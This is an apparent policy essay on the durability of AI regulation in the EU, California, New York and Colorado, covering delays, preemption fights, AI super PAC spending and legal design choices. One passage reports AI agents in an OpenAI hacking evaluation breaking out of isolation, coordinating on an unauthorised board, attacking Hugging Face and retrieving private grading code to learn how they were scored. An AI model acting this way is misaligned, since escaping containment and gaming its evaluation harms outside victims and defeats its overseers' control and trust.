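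Other changes loosened the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires companies only to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, whereas previously they had to ensure that staff knew enough. It also removes machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements, although the Commission must write corresponding ones into machinery law. Some concessions for small companies now extend to medium-sized ones that have outgrown that category. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules, but Parliament and the Council restored that duty.

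For some systems, the delay will amount to an exemption. A company that puts a type of system on the market before the rules apply can generally keep selling that type without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. The new dates give companies another 12 to 16 months to launch systems that qualify for the exemption, and a reason to launch them just before the deadline. Companies that frequently update their software will lose the exemption sooner.

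The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, but if no standard exists, it has to work out for itself what the law requires. By October 2026, two months after the original start date, the standards bodies had still published only one of the standards for high-risk AI systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament.

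But the push to lighten regulation began before the standards were late. EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts, and the standards were first due in April 2025. The European Commission opened its explanation of the proposal with competitiveness and lighter burdens. Missing standards do not explain the weaker training duty or the relief for medium-sized companies. The general-purpose model duties had no official standards either. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026 and used a code of practice instead.

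Lobbying alone does not explain the outcome either. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk and the general-purpose duties. The EU eventually delayed the high-risk duties by less than two years and did not delay the general-purpose duties. Probably the missing standards made a delay hard to oppose, and the campaign for competitiveness made officials willing to change more than the dates. The two causes are hard to separate, partly because company engineers do much of the work on standards committees.

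If the standards are ready in late 2027 and legislators postpone the duties again, the lack of standards was probably not the main obstacle. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has merely postponed the problem. If she is right, the same companies will have the same reason to ask for another delay.

### California and New York

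California's legislators made their largest concessions before they had a law. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did many investors and start-ups that it would not have covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size without considering how people used them.

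Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency and incident reporting. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, followed that approach in SB 53. An audit requirement that would have started in 2030 was removed before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto, and its duties began three months later, on 1 January 2026.

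New York weakened its RAISE Act after the legislature had passed it. The version passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it that December only after legislative leaders had agreed to amend it. The final text drops the ban and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It still requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

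New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, so the state has had nothing to enforce. California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. The most prominent case since it took effect is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, filed less than three weeks ago. The lawsuit isn't a simple test of SB 53, because the state has asked for abatement, a public nuisance remedy that the statute does not provide, and so is evidently relying on other law as well.

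Colorado, California and New York each dropped a duty that would have made companies responsible for the danger itself, and kept mostly duties to disclose and report. Colorado did this after enactment, and the other two did it before the final text. SB 53 has therefore survived partly because it leaves out such a duty, and its survival is little evidence of whether a law as demanding as SB 1047 could have lasted.

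Companies can also challenge disclosure laws in court. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. A district court refused to suspend it, and xAI appealed. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* warns that the case could still weaken transparency laws across the country. Covering only a few firms does not protect a law from lawsuits, because one company is enough to bring a case.

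### Federal preemption

Congress could override all these state laws at once, and Republicans tried twice in 2025 to block state regulation of AI. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. According to EPIC, 40 attorneys general, hundreds of state legislators and hundreds of public interest groups opposed it. Weiser opposed it too, while Polis supported it, although it would have overridden his own state's Act. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the bill. That margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, failed late in the year.

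President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws count as "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's original Act where the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had repealed that Act seven weeks earlier. The privacy group EPIC argues that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled on the federal government's case.

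On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). AB 2013 is among the laws it would displace. Trahan's office said in a document that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal version.

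This was a mixed offer for supporters of SB 53. The federal penalty under the draft would be up to $1 million a day, while California's cap is $1 million per violation. But for three years, the states would lose the power to respond to new dangers from model development. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already begun advertising in Trahan's state, Massachusetts.

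The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar new state duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. In November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. She will have more influence in January, when Democrats take control of the House. Somebody would still have to decide which state laws are stricter. New York's 72-hour deadline would be easy to compare with a federal one, but rules on safety frameworks would be harder to compare.

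The proposals have thus narrowed from covering nearly all state AI regulation for ten years to covering a few duties on developers. Policy feedback may be one reason. The number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024 (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026, *Between Niti and Nyaya*). Each law gives some officials and advocates something to lose, and the moratorium threatened many of them at once. But each law also adds to the patchwork that companies complain about, which increases demand for a single federal standard. So far the laws' defenders have had the easier task, because Congress fails to pass most bills on any subject.

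### Few firms and short lead times

One hypothesis is that AI laws survive better if they cover few firms and take effect quickly. Fewer companies then have a reason to oppose the law, and they have less time to change it before it produces any benefits. The main cases fit:

| | Colorado, original Act | EU high-risk duties | EU general-purpose duties | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
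| Who pays | Companies in many industries | Companies in many industries | Model developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Who gains | People facing AI decisions | The same, and users of products | The public | The public | The public |
| When benefits begin | Never began | From December 2027 | From August 2025 | From January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Original gap before effect | 20 months | 24 to 36 months | 12 months | 3 months | 12 months |
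| Who can amend | Legislature and governor | Parliament and Council, if the Commission proposes | The same | Legislature and governor | Legislature and governor |
| Outside pressure | Lawsuit, federal government | Competitiveness campaign | Calls for a pause | Preemption bills | Preemption bills |
| Result | Replaced before effect | Delayed | Began on time | In force | Narrowed, not yet in effect |

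Colorado's employers and lenders already had trade associations, so they did not have to organise from scratch, and they were present in every legislator's district. The frontier developers were few and rich, which in theory should have made them formidable opponents, since Olson argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones. But they were divided, and Anthropic backed SB 53.

In these five cases the broad laws also had the longest lead times, so the table cannot show which feature matters. The EU's duty to train staff in AI covered every company that provides or uses AI but took effect only six months after the Act did, and legislators still weakened it. This is weak evidence that breadth does more damage than a long lead time. The EU's list of banned practices also applies to everyone and took effect on the same day, yet legislators extended it. Most companies had no plans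 to do any of those things, so the number of firms a rule costs money probably matters more than the number it covers.

Two other cases count against the hypothesis. SB 1047 would have covered only a handful of developers, but it failed because of its requirements. Executive Order 14110 applied to few companies and took effect within months, but a president could revoke it alone. What a law requires and how many people must agree to change it can matter more than how many companies it covers and how soon it takes effect.

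Long lead times may also reflect heavy duties rather than cause repeal or delay themselves. Legislators usually give companies longer to prepare for heavier duties, which attract more opposition whenever they start. The approaching start dates also gave legislators a reason to settle, because the old laws would otherwise have taken effect. The EU finished its amendment six days before the deadline, and Colorado's governor signed the replacement 47 days before the old law was due to start.

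There are only five cases, and they differ in many ways. A feature that has nothing to do with survival and is present in two of the five at random has a 10% chance of matching exactly the two that legislators replaced or delayed. With ten such features, the chance that at least one matches is 65%. Subject, legal system, party control or strictness could each explain the pattern.

A somewhat better comparison begins on 1 January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's replacement law both take effect. Both are mainly disclosure laws and operate under the same federal government, and companies had less than ten months to prepare for the final text of each. Colorado's law covers companies in many industries, while New York's covers a few developers. If Colorado's legislators weaken or delay their law again in 2027 and New York's leave theirs alone, that will be evidence that a law's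 breadth affects whether it survives intact, although xAI's lawsuit, which applies only to Colorado, could also explain the difference.

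## Who has organised for and against AI rules

New York's RAISE Act became an issue in a congressional election before the governor had signed it. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a campaign network funded by AI investors, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores had co-written the Act as a member of the state assembly and was running for Congress. Common Dreams reported that the network cited his sponsorship of the Act, and Bores (2026) recalls that it promised to spend at least $10 million against him. A second network, Public First, later spent more to support him.

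These networks are evidence of policy feedback if AI rules created them. Networks that arose for other reasons can still affect what happens to a rule, but their existence is a poor basis for predicting whether the next rule will attract similar supporters and opponents.

### Where the two networks came from

Both networks rely on super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (2025). Of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and Zac Moffatt for the Republican Mitt Romney. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and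 his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*. The network wants one light federal law in place of what its leaders call a "patchwork of regulation".

At the time, RAISE was waiting for the governor's signature and California's SB 53 was still a bill, so developers did not yet have to comply with either. Only eight weeks earlier, the Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, a measure that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, blames Anthropic's support of state laws. Without it, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily," he told Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

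Even if he is right, that is mostly opposition to bills, which any industry might organise, and feedback in the strict sense needs an existing policy. The complaint about a patchwork is closer to feedback, because states had by then enacted many narrower AI laws, and each new one makes a single federal rule more attractive to companies. But the founders could also copy Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which had helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its largest donors and Vlasto was its spokesman. Investors with that experience might well have tried the same in AI whatever the states did.

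Public First's founders set it up in response to Leading the Future, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. They planned to spend between $50 million and $100 million, according to danieleth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. Two former members of Congress run it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It has a super PAC for each party, a bipartisan one, and a nonprofit called Public First Action that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic (2026) gave the nonprofit $20 million in February, complaining that "vast resources" had gone to opponents of AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July and said that neither gift could be used to influence elections. That restriction probably matters less than it seems to, since the gifts pay for advocacy that would otherwise need other donors' money.

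Other supporters also reacted to the opposition. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said he began giving after he saw Leading the Future raise money and pick candidates (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the other side's spending (Axios, 2026, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). The organisers have an interest in that explanation, but it matches what Eliosoff said.

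So supporters of AI rules mostly organised to oppose a rival, and few had gained anything from a rule. The new groups may still help existing rules last. Public First Action opposes federal preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, so it defends SB 53 and RAISE, although it was not formed because of either law.

The networks' own fundraising claims should be read with some caution. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In August, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) put the total for AI-focused PACs on both sides at $107 million. The larger figure presumably includes pledges, or money held outside the super PACs. Pledges can fall through, and Curi reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift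 of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

### New York's 12th District

Bores's Manhattan district held its primary on 23 June 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg's total of $27 million is higher because it includes allied groups, such as one funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that an early advertisement warned that laws like RAISE would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation.

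Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and co-sponsored RAISE, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them. Leading the Future had defeated the candidate it opposed, but the winner was no friendlier to its aims.

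The result is weak evidence of whether writing an AI law loses a politician votes. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, so the attack may have helped him by making him better known. But the money spent in his favour, nearly twice as much as was spent on the attack, could equally explain his rise.

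Kovacevich thinks the networks' campaigns were partly meant as a message to other politicians. At $8.1 million a target, $100 million pays for twelve campaigns, while state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025. Leading the Future could therefore punish only a few sponsors, and its threat works only if most of the others back down without being targeted. Public First weakens the threat by showing that a sponsor may get help. Any drop in the number or strength of AI bills is a better measure of success than the result of one primary, but nobody seems to have measured it yet.

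### The November results

Published totals for the midterms differ widely because they cover different things. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) combines the crypto and AI industries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) separates the primaries from the general election. *The AI Election* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, counts advertisements by Democratic campaigns and their allies.

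| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs' independent spending, in federal filings to 6 November | Gage |
| About $60 million | Advertisements on tech accountability and AI in 136 federal and governors' races | Tech Oversight |
| $50.7 million | The two main networks, primaries only | Sledge |
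| $48 million | AI safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October | Curi |

Even the $79 million was only about 2% of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). In late October Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, where it could have changed control of Congress. The final share may have been somewhat higher, since Leading the Future's $4.8 million in the South Carolina Senate race alone is 6% of $79 million.

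Gage splits the $72.3 million into $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. Olson's argument about small groups would lead one to expect the industry side to have the larger share. But Public First also had concentrated backing, from one large developer's staff and a number of rich donors. Outside elections, OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to Michigan Public, though this lobbying covered many subjects besides AI rules.

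Both networks advertised high success rates after the primaries. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won, with two still waiting for their votes. Such a figure can mean little if most of the candidates were already favourites. White shows that in 2026 Fairshake won all 74 of the races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

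Leading the Future lost the three competitive general-election races that Gage lists, including South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Public First's Democrats won, among them Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53. Most of its Republicans lost. Leaving aside Leading the Future's winners in safe seats, Gage names 13 candidates whom the networks backed:

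| Backed by | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and party predicts the result for all of the 13 except Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th District, where Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. The list is short and Gage didn't draw it up as a sample, but it shows no clear effect of AI policy.

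Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, set out to make AI money a liability for the candidates who take it. Tech workers and teachers' unions support Guardrails Alliance, and a former Kamala Harris campaign official helps lead Tomorrow Together. All ten of their targets lost, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed. Nine were Republicans in a bad year for their party. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, was a Democrat, so the national swing can't explain his defeat. But he had nearly lost his seat in 2022, so the group that opposed him may have chosen a weak incumbent.

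Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey reported in June. The difference may be because the exit poll combined the two subjects, and because people often call an issue important when a pollster asks about it directly. Opinion may also have changed over the summer.

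Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats. Tech Oversight likewise found that the most common theme in the campaign advertisements linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption. People who live near a data centre notice it and worry about their electricity bills, but nobody is in a similar position with a rule on testing frontier models. Someone who votes against a data centre may never have heard of SB 53, and could lose interest in AI once the developer builds somewhere else. The votes are therefore good evidence that people dislike part of the industry's expansion, but much weaker evidence that safety rules have a constituency.

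### Other possible supporters

Several other groups might defend AI rules without running an election campaign. Only some of them have a stake in a rule before it exists.

| Group | Possible stake | Does it depend on an existing rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers already complying | Money spent on compliance; rivals under the same duties | Yes |
| Evaluators and auditors | Paid work and access to models | Partly, since companies now admit some voluntarily |
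| Insurers | Better data for pricing risks; new customers | Partly, since ordinary liability law already creates risks to insure |
| Employees | Safety of what they build; protection for those who report dangers | No for the first, yes for the second |
| Unions | Jobs and working conditions | No |
| State attorneys general | Power to enforce; the states' authority in general | Yes for the first, no for the second |
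| The public | Less risk of harm | No |

Feedback would be easiest to recognise among developers. Anthropic wrote in July that it had supported the new state transparency laws but that transparency alone was no longer enough. It asked for penalties, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. This is weak evidence of reinforcement, because Anthropic had wanted regulation before any of these laws existed and gave faster progress in AI as its reason for seeking stronger rules. OpenAI supported the moratorium in 2025 and now has a framework written partly for California's law. If it campaigned to keep that law because its rivals must also comply, that would be better evidence, and OpenAI would resemble DuPont after DuPont had invested in substitutes for CFCs.

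Employees have organised without waiting for a rule. Curi names researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research among the donors to candidates who favour regulation, and Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million by October. SB 53 does protect certain employees from retaliation if they report catastrophic risks. The teachers' unions behind Guardrails Alliance are much older than any AI law, and they have concerns about work and schools that a frontier safety rule barely addresses.

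Attorneys general are probably the most useful of these allies, since they can go to court. Forty of them opposed the moratorium in 2025, before SB 53 had given California's attorney general any new power, so most were defending state authority in general. Insurers have been more cautious. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, which suggests they saw more danger than profit in covering them. A rule requiring developers to carry insurance would change that. Detailed incident data might too, but California keeps its incident reports confidential.

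Polls show broad support for AI regulation but little urgency. Anthropic cited a survey in which 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. An NBC poll in March 2026 found that 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. People could hold either opinion whether or not a particular rule existed, and neither poll measured whether they would notice if a legislature repealed one. Colorado's legislators removed most of the duties in their AI Act three months after Anthropic cited the survey.

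### Shocks and public mood

A disaster or a change in public mood may matter more than any of these groups in deciding which rules pass and which survive, and drafters control neither. The thalidomide disaster led the United States to adopt full drug licensing, and the scandal over Grok led the EU to extend its list of banned AI practices. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that such events open a "policy window", which advocates can use if they have a proposal ready. The economist Anthony Downs observed in 1972 that public alarm tends to fade once people see what a solution would cost.

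A shock of this kind occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating AI agents' hacking ability in an environment that should have isolated them. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

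So far, prosecutors and regulators have responded more strongly than legislatures. The EU opened an investigation, and California sued OpenAI in November. The heads of the largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September and later signed a voluntary accord at the White House, though other concerns may also have motivated them. Congress has passed no AI safety law since the attack. The EU had already voted to delay its duties for high-risk AI, and the delay took effect before the end of July.

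It is also hard to attribute the public's mood to the attack. The polls showing that majorities were worried about AI were taken before July, and the Senate rejected the moratorium before then too. Leading the Future spent cautiously in the autumn, but the observers Sledge interviewed attributed this to anger over data centres and jobs. They might have underestimated the attack's effect, since voters heard about the attack, data centres and jobs in the same few months.

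Under Downs's cycle, advocates have little time. If attention halves every three months, a quarter of it is left after six, about when the new Congress meets in January. The governor signed SB 53 a year after its predecessor was vetoed. A federal law written from scratch would probably come too late, but one based on an existing text, such as the FRONTIER Act, might pass in time. The election could matter more than the attack, because it put a party more open to regulation in charge of Congress. Leading the Future points out that a bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate.

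Mood alone cannot explain why some rules did better than others at the same time. Between September 2025 and May 2026, California enacted SB 53 and put it into force while Colorado replaced its AI Act, though people in both states were reading much the same national news. The difference must lie in the states' own politics or in the laws, but these two cases can't show which. The attack gives some support to both views. The EU could investigate under powers it gained only in August, so having a rule in place made a difference. But California's lawsuit relies partly on public nuisance law, which is far older than AI, and an attorney general could have brought such a claim without SB 53.

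The rules can also affect whether the public hears about an incident. Hugging Face was an outside victim, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in quiet. OpenAI has also said that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code. A company could conceal an incident like that much more easily. Even if SB 53 made the company report it, the state's anonymised totals would probably not alarm anyone enough to make them defend the law.

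## Design features that could make a regime last

Drafters can choose when a law's duties begin, who pays for enforcement, who can sue and who can change the rules, although they cannot control the public mood or the timing of the next incident. Scholars have studied most of these choices in taxation, pensions and environmental law, but hardly at all in AI, so applying their findings to AI is mostly inference.

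### Giving people a stake

A law that helps people soon, in a way they notice, should gain defenders before its opponents can change it. Few people noticed the tax cuts in the 2009 stimulus, so the cuts won it little support. In March 2021 Congress approved a more visible benefit, monthly payments to parents. EconoFact's *Enacting Lasting Policies in an Era of Gridlock* (2021) predicted that the payments would build support and be hard to cut back, but Congress let them end that December. One Democrat's opposition was enough to block an extension in an evenly divided Senate, so the case is limited evidence about whether visible benefits last. Still, millions of people lost a benefit they had noticed. Congress did extend the same law's health insurance subsidies, which insurers and hospitals wanted as well as patients.

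A frontier safety rule can provide few direct benefits in its first months. The closest may be a warning that someone can use, such as the state telling hospitals and banks about a weakness that a developer has reported. Starting the duties early also leaves opponents fewer legislative sessions in which to remove them before they take effect, as Colorado's first law suggests. But an early start gives companies that cannot comply in time a good argument for delay.

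Compliance investments mostly weaken companies' opposition to a rule rather than turning them into supporters. Suppose a company must spend $20 million on a monitoring system and $2 million a year to run it. Before it builds the system, repeal would save it $22 million in the first year. Afterwards, repeal would save only $2 million a year, which is hardly worth a campaign, though the company would still be better off without the rule. It becomes a supporter only if the rule makes its investment more valuable, as restrictions on CFCs did for DuPont's substitutes.

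Tradable pollution permits could help a regime last because repeal would make them worthless to the companies that hold them. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) uses them as an example of how a climate coalition could protect its policy after losing power. According to EconoFact, the permit laws of the 1980s also left behind officials who knew how to run such schemes, and states with this kind of capacity have been more open to stronger climate policy. But states that care about the climate would probably build the capacity anyway, so it is unclear which caused which. In AI, the closest equivalent to these permits might be a safety certificate that customers or insurers ask for.

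Funding a regulator from fees makes it harder for opponents to weaken it by cutting its budget. About a third of the US federal budget needs a new vote every year, so opponents who cannot repeal a law can still withhold money from the agency that enforces it. New York's charges on large developers avoid this problem, and MultiState notes that California's law has no equivalent. But an agency funded by fees has to bargain with the companies that pay it, as the drug user fees show. Independent funding also does little for an agency whose head doesn't want to spend it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress cannot withhold it, but in February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop work, and in July Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half.

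When people can enforce their rights themselves, enforcement does not depend on the agency alone. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish a duty that binds an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. They cite a review that checked public records for 45 federal requirements on AI and could verify fewer than 40% as implemented. A duty owed only to the government can thus lapse without anyone repealing it.

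The US government's rules for its own use of AI give mixed evidence on which duties survive. Agencies had to list their AI systems from December 2020. A 2024 memorandum added notice to affected people, a chance to opt out, human review and appeals. The memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 kept the lists, human oversight and appeals but dropped notice and the chance to opt out. Appeals and notice are both useful to individuals, but only appeals survived, and without notice people may not know they have anything to appeal.

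The main weakness of enforceable rights is that companies fear them more than almost anything else in a bill. New York's RAISE Act states that it creates no private right to sue, according to Pozza and colleagues. A rule against catastrophes also has few identifiable right-holders until one happens. The best candidates for such rights are probably employees who report dangers and customers whom a developer failed to warn.

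### Duties that tighten when set risks appear

Patashnik's advice for preventing backlash includes making a programme more redistributive only once it is established. The equivalent for AI would be to begin with light duties and add heavier ones later. A legislature could leave the heavier duties to a future vote or write them into the law from the start.

*Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar 2019) calls a statute "dynamic" if it adjusts to events by criteria that legislators set in advance. US tax brackets, for example, rise with inflation, and some unemployment benefits depend on a state's unemployment rate. For AI, a law could require a developer to hire outside auditors once any model passes a specified test of its ability to help make a biological weapon. Developers who doubt that a model will pass the test soon have little reason to fight the provision, and those it later affects cannot say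 they had no warning.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports Amodei's view that AI may require more aggressive regulation if it becomes more of a threat. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complains that legislation moves far more slowly than AI. A trigger written into law now could bring in stricter rules when they are needed, without waiting for new legislation that would probably come too late.

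Kysar accepts that such laws are hard to design, because legislators need good information at the start, and thinks they work best where a reliable number exists. No taxpayer controls the inflation rate, but an AI developer may run the test that decides whether its own duties increase. Anthropic complained that its old policy created this perverse incentive. Someone else should run the test, or at least be able to repeat it.

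Opponents may also wait until the trigger is about to take effect to organise against it. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that automatically cut Medicare's payments to doctors if spending grew too fast. Between 2003 and 2014 it passed 17 temporary measures to stop the cuts, and in 2015 it abolished the formula. Doctors organised much harder against imminent cuts than they had when the cuts were a distant possibility. Frontier AI developers are at least as able to organise as doctors were.

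### Power to update the rules

An agency with delegated power can update a rule without a new vote each time. Levinson and Sachs list delegation to a sympathetic agency among the ways to protect a policy. According to Pozza and colleagues, New York's office can add reporting requirements and can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of some of the state's own requirements. Accepting federal compliance could reduce companies' complaints about duplication, but it could also let a weak federal rule replace a stronger state one.

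An agency might not use the power it has. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how procedural requirements and the risk of lawsuits have made US agencies reluctant to write or revise rules. They rely more on guidance and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to see and contest. The European Commission's slowness over its compute threshold suggests that the problem extends beyond the US.

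Adler and Walker (2020) argue in *Delegation and Time* that when Congress doesn't revisit a statute, the agency ends up applying decades-old instructions to problems that the legislators who voted for them never considered. They want Congress to reauthorise such laws regularly. Relying on old statutes has since become a practical problem as well as a democratic one. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so a federal agency that stretches an old law to cover a new kind of AI is more likely to lose in court.

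### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Such a clause could cut a regime short, but *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) gives several reasons to use one. Legislators who know little about a new risk can act now and correct their mistakes at renewal, when public fear may also have faded. Lobbyists have more reason to tell the truth, because they will need the same legislators' trust again in a few years.

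A temporary law is also worth less to those who gain from it. If the benefit is the same every year and the annual discount factor is δ, a law that lasts *n* years is worth (1 − δⁿ) times as much as a permanent one. If δ is 0.9, a five-year law is worth about 41% as much. Its opponents also lose less, so they should fight less hard to block it.

The drawback comes at renewal, when supporters have to pass the law again. Suppose a bill must get through two chambers and a governor, and each has an independent 80% chance of siding with the rule's supporters. Opponents can repeal a permanent law only if they win all three, so it has a 99.2% chance of surviving one attempt. Supporters of an expiring law have to win all three to renew it, which gives them a 51.2% chance. In reality the three decisions are linked, often by party, which narrows the gap. Gersen says more generally that blocking a repeal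 is almost certainly easier than passing a law.

A sunset should therefore favour rules with organised beneficiaries. Some of Gersen's examples fit this pattern. Congress renewed a tax credit for hiring certain workers, and at one point made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. It let the ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, although party politics could explain that just as well. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) traces a subsidy that legislators adopted as a local fix for a temporary problem, and that grew until it was exceedingly difficult to repeal. But Congress also let a tax break for employers' legal-services plans expire in 1992, and Gersen finds no general pattern of automatic renewal or automatic termination.

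Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* for a presumption against temporary laws. Expiry dates give legislators repeated chances to extract support from interest groups, and they make planning harder for companies and governments. She also doubts that legislators learn much by waiting. Her last point is weaker for frontier AI, where a few years of incident reports could show a good deal if the law requires someone to collect them. A Lawfare article criticizes many state AI laws for having neither a sunset clause nor adequate support for gathering data on whether they work.

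Expiry dates don't reliably win support either. Underhill and Ayres (2022) asked people how much they supported various laws, some with expiry dates and some without. The expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. If AI safety rules come to be seen as liberal, a drafter who adds an expiry date to win over conservatives may give up having the rules stay in force by default without gaining conservative support.

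American states began adopting sunset laws, which require periodic reviews of agencies, in 1976. About half of them did so, but enthusiasm faded because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a much more positive recent study, covering 1963 to 2022, which implies that agency sunsets raised GDP per person by 27% to 60% over time. Effects that large are hard to believe from reviews of state boards, and they suggest that the method picked up other differences between states. The institute favours sunsets and employs one of the study's authors. Quandt's conclusion in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* is more plausible than those numbers. He writes that sunsets work only if legislators really might let the law lapse and really do review it.

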